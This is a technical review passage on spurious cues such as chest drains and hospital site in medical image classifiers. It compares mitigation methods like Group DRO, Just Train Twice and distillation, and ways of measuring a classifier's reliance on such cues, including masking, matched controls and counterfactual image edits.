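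Fay and colleagues prefer MIMM-X to rebalancing because MIMM-X's accuracy changed least between test sets and was the highest on the inverted one. But rebalancing was nearly five percentage points more accurate on the balanced set, and both methods removed nearly all information about the two cues from the diagnostic features. The advantage of MIMM-X is mainly practical, since rebalancing for two cues required adding 224% more images to the training set, and each further cue doubles the number of combinations to equalise.

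On chest X-rays with sex and age as cues for fluid around the lung, both methods scored about 70% on the inverted set and 76% on the balanced one. In the last experiment, only sex had an artificial correlation with the disease. Age and the presence of other lung diseases kept their natural distributions, and the penalty applied to all three. MIMM-X scored 70.2% on the inverted set, rebalancing 69.4% and ordinary training 57.4%. On the balanced set, every method, including ordinary training, scored between 70.9% and 72.9%.

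## Rebalancing, worst-group training and other ways to change what is learned

In Müller and Berens's chest X-ray experiment, rebalancing left some of the cue in the features but performed as well as the best feature penalties on the inverted test set. A classifier can encode information about a drain without using it to make predictions. Several other training methods are designed only to stop the classifier from using the cue, which is a weaker goal than removing it from the features. They differ mainly in what developers must supply, which may be cue labels, hospital labels, outlines of the disease or, in most cases, counterexample images.

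### Ten counterexamples in a thousand

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pneumothorax images, 990 with a drain and 10 without, and 1,000 healthy images with the proportions reversed. Rebalancing gives each undrained pneumothorax a weight of 50 and each drained one a weight of about 0.5, so that each group counts as 500 images and one undrained case counts as much as 99 drained ones. If developers instead repeat the undrained images until they match the drained ones in number, the classifier trains on each of those 10 X-rays almost 2,000 times in 20 passes through the data.

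Repeating images adds no new patients. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The effective sample size for these 1,000 diseased images is about 40.

A large network can also memorise the 10 images. It might link one patient's oddly shaped collarbone and another's necklace to the label, and keep using the drain for the other 990. The training loss is then close to zero on every image, so giving the 10 images a weight of 50 has almost no effect. A new patient with an untreated pneumothorax won't have that collarbone or necklace, so the network classifies the X-ray as healthy.

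Developers can instead discard images until all four combinations of cue and label are equally common, which here leaves 40. So small a set can still be useful if the network has already learned general visual features from other pictures. The usual test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes, in which 95% of birds appear on the matching background. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Classifiers are compared by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of cue and label the classifier handles worst. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for training on an equalised subset, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training.

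### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Each group g contains the n_g images that share one combination of cue and label. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it exponentially with the group's current loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Undrained pneumothoraces therefore gain weight only while the classifier misclassifies them.

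This method also fails when the network memorises its training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) trained networks on Waterbirds with and without measures against overfitting. The table gives their worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Ordinary, training set | Ordinary, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
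| Standard settings | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, both networks fit every training image. On a second benchmark, hair colour in celebrity photographs, Group DRO then did no better than ordinary training (41.1% with either method). When a penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, ordinary training makes its errors mostly in the small group, and Group DRO reduces the errors there.

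Because small groups overfit more, Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training cases in the group and C is a setting. In the drain example, the added term is about ten times as large for the 10 undrained cases as for the 990 drained ones. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. But most of the benefit of Group DRO seems to come from giving rare groups more weight, by whatever method. After equal tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with fixed weights and 91.4% with Group DRO. On the celebrity photographs, it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively.

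A lower worst-group loss doesn't guarantee that a classifier finds rare diseases. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a Group DRO classifier missed 89% of the rare findings in MIMIC chest X-rays, and 81% after its decision thresholds were adjusted.

### Where the cue labels come from

Rebalancing and Group DRO both need a cue label for every training image, and chest X-ray collections rarely include these labels. For ChestX-ray14, Pedersen and colleagues combined two sets of drain labels from earlier work. Non-experts had labelled 3,709 pneumothorax images by hand, and a network trained on those labels had labelled the images without pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen trained a drain detector for CheXpert that reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and kept only the X-rays that the detector classified with the highest confidence.

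Small labelling errors are a serious problem when the heavily weighted group is tiny. If a detector misses the drain in 2% of the 990 cases that have one, it adds about 20 images to the 10 that have no drain. About two thirds of the images in that group would then show a drain.

Language models are a newer source of labels. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 describe what individual features of an X-ray network respond to and score each from 0 to 10 as a spurious cue. Thirty-eight features scored 8 or more, including ones for chest tubes, ECG leads and the text printed along the top of the image. The paper used these 38 features to label drains automatically.

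### Training on the first model's errors

Just Train Twice does not need cue labels on the training images. Developers train an ordinary classifier for a limited time and collect the training images it gets wrong. They then train a second classifier from scratch, repeating those images many times. If the first classifier relies on the drain, its errors should include most undrained pneumothoraces.

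Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds in *Just Train Twice* (2021). The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these images made up only 19.1% of the set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO. It was still 86% when each error was replaced with a random image from the same group, so the benefit came from the mixture of groups rather than from the particular images.

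The first classifier has to learn the cue without memorising the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the method worked best when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 passes through the data. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the method can fail if the first model overfits. In the drain example, a network that has memorised all 10 undrained cases makes no errors on them, so the second stage has no misclassified cases to repeat.

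Another difficulty is that some medical labels are wrong, including some of the ChestX-ray14 diagnoses, which software extracted from written reports. When the first classifier predicts the correct diagnosis for a mislabelled X-ray, the prediction counts as an error, so the image is added to the error set and the second classifier trains repeatedly on the wrong label.

### Retraining only the last layer

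Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary training often learns the right features but weights them badly. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, even though the background alone was enough to predict the training labels.

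One remedy keeps the network and replaces only its last layer. Developers train the new layer on a small set in which all combinations of cue and label are equally common. This training takes minutes, and on Waterbirds the method reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy, slightly above Group DRO. The main training set needs no cue labels.

The balanced set works best if the network has not trained on it, since features may look more reliable on images the network has already fitted. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) therefore splits the training data, using one part to learn the features and the other to train the last layer. With only 10 undrained pneumothoraces, though, a balanced set has at most 40 images. The last layer of a common network such as ResNet-50 takes 2,048 inputs, so it could fit 40 images perfectly in countless ways. Kirichenko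 and colleagues limit this by penalising the weights so that most become zero.

Last-layer retraining also fails if the features don't encode the disease. In one artificial test, the cue was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the real signal was a small photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle, the features contained too little information to tell cars from trucks reliably. A faint pneumothorax beside a bright plastic tube may be closer to this case than to a bird on a lake. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to medical images and found that it can improve results for the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious cues. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, suggest that one reason is that networks can discard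 useful information in their later layers. They retrain on features selected from all layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Invariant risk minimisation across hospitals

Developers often know which hospital an image came from even when they don't know what it shows besides the disease. Invariant risk minimisation uses these hospital labels in training. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the aim as finding features for which the same last layer minimises the loss at each training hospital.

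In this example, 25% of patients at each of two hospitals have a pneumothorax. At the first, 80% of those patients have a chest drain, as do 10% of the others, who have one for another reason. At the second, the figures are 40% and 20%. A patient with a drain therefore has a 73% chance of pneumothorax at the first hospital and a 40% chance at the second. No last layer that uses the drain can be optimal at both hospitals, so requiring the same layer to be optimal at both excludes the drain as a cue. If all hospitals used drains in the same way, this requirement would not exclude the drain, however many hospitals there were.

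Enforcing the requirement exactly is difficult. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives the usual approximation, where R^e is the average loss in hospital e and α sets the strength of the penalty:

$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R^{e}(f) + \alpha \,\big\| \nabla_{t}\, R^{e}(t \cdot f)\big|_{t=1} \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The factor t multiplies all of the classifier's outputs. If making them more or less confident would lower the loss in one hospital, the gradient of that hospital's loss with respect to t is not zero, and training penalizes the classifier.

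In clinical images, real signs of disease can also violate this requirement. If a lung finding is ten times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, a patient with the finding has a 77% chance of disease where prevalence is 25%, but only a 34% chance where it is 5%. Developers would have to equalise prevalence between hospitals first, or the penalty would discourage the model from using the finding.

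The penalty can also be small for a classifier that is not invariant. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a simplified model, that a classifier can match the ideal one on nearly all training images and behave like an ordinary classifier on the rest. It would also behave like an ordinary classifier on most images from a sufficiently different hospital.

Invariance training may be possible without hospital labels. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a variant of invariant risk minimization that infers the groups from auxiliary information, which for X-rays could be the scanner model or the date.

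### Training without counterexamples

All these methods need the cue and the disease to disagree somewhere.

| Method | Labels on training images | Where counterexamples must exist |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing, Group DRO | Cue | Training set |
| Just Train Twice | None | Training set |
| Last-layer retraining | None | Small balanced set with cue labels |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Hospital | At least one training hospital |

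If all 1,000 diseased images show a drain and no healthy image does, reweighting cannot help, because there are no diseased images without a drain, or healthy images with one, to give more weight. A classifier that uses the drain and one that uses the lung give the same label to every training image, so favouring the second requires an assumption from outside the data.

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, assume that the cue predicts the label better than the disease does. Their method, SITAR, compresses each image into a short list of numbers and encourages each number to represent a separate aspect of the image. It then measures how strongly each number correlates with the label, v, and adds random noise in proportion:

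$$\bar z = z + \alpha\,(v \odot e), \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here z is the list of numbers and α is the amount of noise. The classifier is trained to predict the label from the noisy version and to give nearly the same output with and without the noise. Pal and colleagues prove that, when α is small, this training penalises the classifier's sensitivity to each number in proportion to v².

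They tested SITAR on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in every training image and mostly contradicted it in the test images. Ordinary training and Just Train Twice scored 0%, and SITAR scored 70.3%. The experiment satisfies the assumption by design, since a quarter of the labels disagree with the digit's shape. In clinical images, an obvious sign of disease could correlate with the label as strongly as a drain does, and the noise would then suppress the sign as well. On Waterbirds without counterexamples, SITAR's worst-group accuracy was only 31.0%, compared with 23.9% for ordinary training.

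The one medical test of SITAR used microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, three for training and two for testing. SITAR's accuracy at the new hospitals was 83.3%, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training. Its results varied by 2.1 points between runs, so the 1.7-point gain could be due to chance. Pal and colleagues used the standard training split for this test, so they did not test SITAR on training data without counterexamples.

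*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* uses another kind of outside information, scores from a language model. A language model can identify a chest tube as a treatment, however strongly tubes correlate with pneumothorax in the training images. But the paper uses the scores to produce cue labels, and if every pneumothorax in the training set has a chest tube, labelling the tubes correctly doesn't add any images of pneumothorax without one.

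### Showing the classifier where the disease is

Radiologists can outline the disease on the training images. Saab, Hooper and colleagues studied this approach in 2022, calling it spatial specificity. *SpurCon* (2026), a newer method for medical images, cites their work. SIIM-ACR, a public pneumothorax collection, already has such outlines, and Kina and Petersen used them to label any image with a non-empty outline as diseased.

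An ordinary label says only that there is a pneumothorax somewhere in the image. An outline gives a label m for each of the P pixels, and the network learns to output a probability s for each:

$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Big[m_p \log s_p + (1-m_p)\log(1-s_p)\Big]$$

If a drain crosses the chest wall and ends in the pocket of air, the pixels showing the drain outside the pocket have the label "not pneumothorax", so training penalizes a network that marks the whole tube as disease. An image of a drained pneumothorax can therefore supply pixel-level counterexamples even if the dataset has no image-level ones.

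This protection is incomplete. The network classifies each pixel partly from its surroundings, so it can still use a nearby drain as evidence of air. The part of the drain inside the air pocket is also labelled as disease. A diffuse cue such as scanner noise covers diseased and healthy pixels alike, so the outline does not separate it from the disease. Radiologists also have to draw the outlines, which takes much longer than recording a diagnosis.

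### Learning from a teacher trained on cleaner data

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Boland and colleagues trained the teacher on a fifth of the data, free of the cue, and the student on the remaining images, which contained it. They attached small classifiers, called probes, to the inner layers of both networks. The student's loss was

$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_i^{\text{student}} \,\|\, q_i^{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

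where p and q are the probabilities from the probes at layer i, and D_KL measures how far they differ.

They used inner layers because of an experiment with artificial cues on CheXpert. A network trained with random noise as the cue became overconfident in its earliest layers, while one trained with a small square became overconfident mainly in later layers. The first layers can detect a simple texture like noise, but recognising a square takes more processing. Matching only the final outputs therefore fails to prevent much of the damage in earlier layers.

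The cue and the label agreed in 95% of the training images. The next table shows the difference in sensitivity between images that followed this correlation and images that broke it. The ideal difference is zero.

| Method | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the cue | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
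| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Distillation | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Group DRO and Just Train Twice hardly helped, but the comparison may be unfair to them. Boland and colleagues used the settings recommended by the original papers without tuning them for these images, and distillation had clean images that the other methods lacked. The benefit of matching inner layers is clearer, because that comparison holds the clean images constant. When the cue agreed perfectly with the label, matching only the final outputs left differences of 0.83, 0.66 and 0.42, while matching inner layers as well reduced them to 0.38, 0.08 and 0.04.

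Although the student can thus be trained without counterexamples, the teacher usually needs them. For drains, a clean set consists of X-rays without drains, so its diseased images are undrained pneumothoraces, which were scarce to begin with. A fairly small set may be enough, since on skin images a teacher trained on 56 pictures still reduced the student's dependence on the cue. The teacher's images can also come from another hospital, although about 400 from MIMIC helped less than about 140 from CheXpert.

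The teacher's images have to be clean. When noise or a fixed square appeared in just 5% of the diseased images, the student's performance visibly declined, but the moving square did little harm even at 15%. All these cues were artificial, and no experiment tested the method on real drains.

### When the hospital changes

Boland and colleagues' student models also did well on X-rays from MIMIC, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76, compared with 0.46 to 0.69 for ordinary training. The MIMIC images did not contain the artificial cues, so the test shows that the student models had learned to use information from the lungs, but it does not show how they would respond to the cues at a new hospital.

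In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined transfer on a much larger scale, with patients' age, sex and race as the cues. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC, using ordinary training, resampling, Group DRO, two adversarial methods and weight averaging, and tested them on five other collections. Their main measure was the gap between patient groups in the share of sick patients each network missed.

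On images from the same source as the training data, Group DRO and gradient reversal could reduce the gaps between groups while keeping a similar AUROC. For an enlarged heart, they could close a gap of about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults that ordinary training had left. On images from other sources, the result depended on the disease and the cue. For fluid around the lung, with age as the cue, the gaps on the two kinds of images had a correlation of 0.98 across networks. For pneumothorax, with sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps on images from the training source tended to have larger ones on images from other sources. Of the 16 combinations of disease and cue, five had a negative correlation and three more had a weak positive one. Overall AUROC transferred consistently.

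A gap between groups can reappear at a new hospital because the change affects some patients more than others. One ordinary network, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate there. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, a difference its developers could not have predicted from the Stanford data.

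Yang and colleagues then compared ways to choose a network using only data from the original hospital. Choosing the one whose features revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, gradient reversal transferred best on average. This is evidence against settling for a classifier whose output ignores the cue while its features still encode it, because a new hospital can change how that information affects the output. The evidence is weaker than the reported P value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ suggests. A rank test on 42 settings per method cannot produce a value that small, so it was probably calculated from the 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Also, unlike drains, age and sex can have a real connection with disease.

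### Choosing settings on images that contain the cue

Every method in this section has settings, such as how long to train or how heavily to weight rare images, and developers choose them by performance on a validation set. If that set has the same proportions as the 2,000 images in the drain example, a classifier that uses only the drain is right 99% of the time. Developers who choose by average accuracy would therefore prefer it to a classifier that uses only the lung and is right for 85% of patients in every group.

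Choosing settings by average accuracy can undo any of these methods. In Just Train Twice, repeating the misclassified examples only once is the same as ordinary training, so a search over settings can switch the method off. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the celebrity photographs. Both reduced figures are lower than those for ordinary training with well-chosen settings.

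Methods that need no cue labels for training therefore still need them for validation. A small number can be enough. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled photographs did as well as the full validation set, though half as many lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. The number of counterexamples matters more than the total. With only 10 pneumothoraces without a chest drain, for example, a measured sensitivity of 85% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish most settings.

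Kina and Petersen built this difficulty into their experiments by giving the validation images the same correlation between drain and pneumothorax as the training images. They recalibrated the finished classifier instead of retraining its last layer. Boland and colleagues tried distillation under similar conditions, on artificial brain scans in which cue and disease agreed in 65% of cases in every split. Distillation still reduced the difference in sensitivity significantly, but not to the level of a network trained without the cue. The teacher had again been trained on clean scans, so it supplied the information missing from the validation set.

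## How much of a classifier's accuracy came from the cues

A classifier's AUROC does not show how much of it comes from spurious cues. Researchers have tried to measure that contribution by retraining with the anatomy hidden, by testing on cases chosen so that the cue cannot help, and by changing only the cue in an image.

### Hiding the anatomy

If a network can recognise a disease in images that no longer show the diseased part, something else in those images must predict the label. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested this on 2,594 skin images from ISIC and 872 from a teaching atlas. They made three altered versions of each image. The first blacked out the lesion but left its outline and the surrounding skin. The second covered the outline too, with a black rectangle. In the third, the rectangle was at least 250 by 250 pixels,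 about 70% of the 299-by-299 image. They trained a new network on each version and tested it on images altered the same way.

On the ISIC images, AUROC was about 0.86 with the lesion visible, 0.77 with the lesion blacked out and 0.71 with the large rectangle. Entirely black images gave 0.50, which is chance level. Networks trained on ISIC also did much better than chance on atlas images without the lesion, so the two collections probably share some cues.

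The large rectangle still leaves some information of clinical use, though Bissoto and colleagues argue that it leaves none. They kept any rectangle that was already larger than 250 pixels, so the network could still pick out the biggest lesions, and melanomas tend to be bigger than benign lesions. They also point out that the networks scored a higher AUROC than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved in a separate benchmark with the lesions in full view. This is a poor comparison of skill, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and had not trained on thousands of others from the same archive.

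In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They hid either the area within the exact outline of the lungs or the whole rectangle around them, and also trained networks on the lungs alone. AUROC for effusion (fluid around the lung) stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 across the versions. For pneumonia it was at least 0.74 even with the rectangle hidden. Cues such as age and sex explain only part of the result, since a simple statistical model using birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia.

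Some real signs of disease may also lie outside the mask, such as effusion, which collects around the lung. Sourget and colleagues therefore showed a sample of the images to a radiology resident, who found only 2 of the 35 abnormalities in X-rays with the lungs masked out. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which a lung mask does not cover.

Their results for glaucoma, on 1,345 photographs of the retina, looked more reassuring. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. AUROC was 0.68 for full images, 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 without the rectangle around it. But a cue can also lie inside the anatomy. A network trained only on the discs scored 0.78, and when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, its AUROC jumped to 1.0. It had apparently learned to use the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign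 of glaucoma. (The enlarged area also showed a rim of retina, which may have contributed.)

Masks leave diffuse cues in place, so Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, removed the disease from the training data instead. They changed the contrast or sharpness of half of 46,894 normal chest X-rays and trained networks to tell the altered images from the unaltered ones. Although the networks were trained without any COVID-19 cases, the contrast network separated infected from uninfected patients on COVIDx, a public collection, with an AUROC of 0.81, and the sharpness network did so with 0.84. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, both networks scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

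### Why sufficient cues may still go unused

All of these experiments show that a classifier can reach a certain accuracy from the cues alone, but they do not show that a classifier given the whole image uses the cues. The lesion may be so informative that its surroundings add little.

Subtracting the scores does not solve this. The covered skin images beat chance by 0.21 and the full images by 0.36, which might suggest that cues supply more than half of the performance. But suppose that the lesion and the rest of the image give independent scores with bell-shaped distributions, and that the full classifier combines them in the best way. Let d be the distance between the average scores of malignant and benign cases, in standard deviations, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Then

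$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d_{\text{full}}^2 = d_{\text{lesion}}^2 + d_{\text{rest}}^2$$

If a classifier scores 0.71 on the surroundings alone and 0.86 on the full image, then under one set of assumptions it would score 0.82 on the lesion alone. The surroundings would then add only 0.04, even though the classifier reaches 0.71 without the lesion. Other assumptions give other figures, and retraining on covered images cannot show which assumptions are right.

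Testing a classifier on masked images after training it on full ones comes closer to measuring how much it relied on the cues. When Sourget and colleagues did this, the classifier did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs, for all five conditions they studied. When it could see only the area inside the exact lung outlines, its performance fell to around chance for three of them. This suggests that the classifier relied heavily on the surroundings, but the lung-only images may also have been harder because they look less like ordinary X-rays than images with the lungs blacked out. Performance improved considerably when the classifier could see the whole rectangle around the lungs, which includes the heart and the edges where fluid collects.

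They also tested their networks on ChestX-ray14. Those trained on images without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on full images. The low scores may mean that the cues did not carry over to another hospital. But the change in image type may also have lowered them, because all the test images were full X-rays. Networks trained only on lungs had the same disadvantage and did little better (0.51 to 0.67).

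### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

Splitting the test set requires no retraining or masking, so it measures the finished classifier on real images. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained pneumothorax classifiers on 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 controls with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The table gives AUROC for different selections of the pneumothorax cases.

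| Pneumothorax cases | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with a drain | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had earlier found a wider gap on ChestX-ray14, with 0.94 for drained cases and 0.77 for undrained ones. Because the controls are the same kind of image in every row, the middle score is roughly the average of the other two. A developer could therefore report anything from 0.77 to 0.85 on CheXpert by changing the share of drained cases. More training data narrowed the gap on CheXpert only slightly, from 0.10 with 4,000 images to 0.08 with 24,000.

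The gap in score between cases with and without a chest drain may have causes other than the classifier's use of the drain. Doctors leave some small pneumothoraces undrained and drains shrink the others, so the pneumothoraces in the two groups may differ in how hard they are to see. Patients with drains may also be sicker and more likely to lie down for the X-ray. Whatever the reason for the gap, the score for undrained cases matters most, because those patients are still untreated.

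### Hip fractures in matched patients

Matching can balance a test set on many variables at once. For each patient with the disease, researchers pick a healthy patient who is as similar as possible in every recorded variable. If the matches are good, a classifier that detects only those variables scores 0.50 on the test set.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied this to 23,557 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. The image features that predicted a fracture also predicted the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Hospital variables such as these, without any image, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, better than the image classifier did. The table shows how the image classifier performed as the matching became stricter.

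| Patients without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the test set | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched for hospital variables | 0.52 |

Matching only for age and sex, as many studies do, would have revealed almost nothing. The last row is strong evidence against the classifier because the fracture remains visible after matching, so a network that could detect it would still have ranked these patients correctly.

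However, this result applies to this network, not to hip X-rays in general. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a classifier that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. That classifier first cropped the X-ray to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels around the hip joint. The New York network shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299, which may have erased fine fracture lines, and Badgeley and colleagues then reduced its output to ten numbers. The New York network also learned from only 572 images with fractures. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match, so the test may have missed some cues there, but those cues alone seem unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.99.

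Some of the matched variables are real risk factors. Older and lighter people break their hips more often, and a system that works without a doctor could reasonably use that information. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age and history would count the same evidence twice when reading the classifier's output. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the classifier's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent, which gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

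### Adding and removing the cue in the same image

Matching compares different patients, who may differ in unrecorded ways. A counterfactual image is an edited copy of one patient's image in which, ideally, only the cue has changed. If f is the classifier, x the original and x′ the copy, the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| measures how strongly the output depends on the cue.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2024) introduced FastDiME, a method for making such copies. FastDiME adds noise to the image and then removes it in small steps. A separate classifier, trained to recognise the cue, steers each step towards an image with or without it. In the later steps, the method also finds the region that is changing and restores the original pixels everywhere else.

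The test of FastDiME used diagnostic classifiers trained on data in which the cue appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images and, respectively, 0%, 25% or 50% of the healthy ones. At 50% the cue carries no information about the disease. The last column gives the average change in predicted probability after the edit.

| Disease and cue | Diseased images with cue | AUROC, training correlation | AUROC, balanced | Change after edit |
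|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Skin cancer, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The change in output grows with the correlation, as it should. But editing pacemakers changed the output by 0.12 even when pacemakers were useless for diagnosis, so much of the 0.15 change at 75% probably comes from the editing itself. For rulers, the change at 75% is only 0.01 above this background level.

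In the classifier trained with a drain in every pneumothorax image, adding a drain raised the predicted probability of pneumothorax by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. A classifier trained this way should respond strongly to both edits. Either the removal left parts of the drain behind, or the classifier had also learned other signs that a patient had received treatment. In both cases, the average change in predicted probability understates how much the classifier relies on cues.

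Global properties seem easier to edit. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, checked their edits with separate classifiers. Reversing the apparent direction of the X-ray beam succeeded in 99.6% of cases, while adding or removing a medical device succeeded in 72.9%. They then trained ten effusion classifiers on data in which effusion was increasingly correlated with beam direction. Reversing the direction changed 11% of the diagnoses when there was no correlation and 47% when it was strongest. AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout, so it would not have revealed the classifiers' reliance on beam direction.

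An edit can isolate a cue only if the image generator has learned to separate it from everything else, but generators learn from the same kind of correlated data as classifiers. *RoentMod* (2025) reports that its synthetic chest X-rays often showed an enlarged heart whatever finding the user requested. If adding a pacemaker also enlarges the heart, a change in the classifier's diagnosis may be correct. Weng and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training their cue classifier on diseased images only.

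### Removing the hospital from Parkinson's scans

Researchers can also edit a network's internal features instead of the image. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for a classifier of brain MRI scans from 426 people with Parkinson's disease and 409 healthy people at nine sites. They trained a generative model to estimate what the features in the network's penultimate layer would have been without the site's influence. Removing that influence lowered AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing the influence of sex changed it by 0.004.

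Vigneshwaran and colleagues attribute the whole loss of 0.09 to the use of site as a shortcut. Site could plausibly account for that much. Suppose two sites are the same size, and two thirds of the participants at one and one third at the other have Parkinson's. Assuming bell-shaped distributions as before, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.65 within each site would reach 0.74 overall by also using the site.

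But the same loss could occur without any shortcut. If one site recruited patients with more advanced disease, signs of advanced disease would help identify that site, and removing everything related to the site could remove those signs too. An earlier study from the same research group makes this a serious possibility. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson’s disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024) list differences between sites in diagnostic criteria and patient characteristics, as well as in scanners and image quality. They doubt that anyone can fully separate these effects from the disease without harming the classifier.

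Comparing patients only with healthy people from the same site would help show what the removal deleted, because the classifier could not use site to tell them apart. The AUROC within each site would stay about the same if the classifier had used site purely as a shortcut, but would fall if the removal had also deleted signs of disease. The remaining 0.65 may also depend on cues, since Vigneshwaran and colleagues removed only the ones they had named.

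The features contained information about sex even though its effect was negligible. Souza and colleagues froze a Parkinson's classifier trained on scans from 41 centres and predicted sex from its features with 75% accuracy, compared with 65% for always answering "male". Sex had no significant association with Parkinson's in their data, so it was of little use for diagnosis. Site, which they could predict with 71% accuracy, was significantly associated with Parkinson's. In their statistical analysis, it accounted for about half of the link between the true diagnosis and the predicted one.

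### Why the effects differ in size

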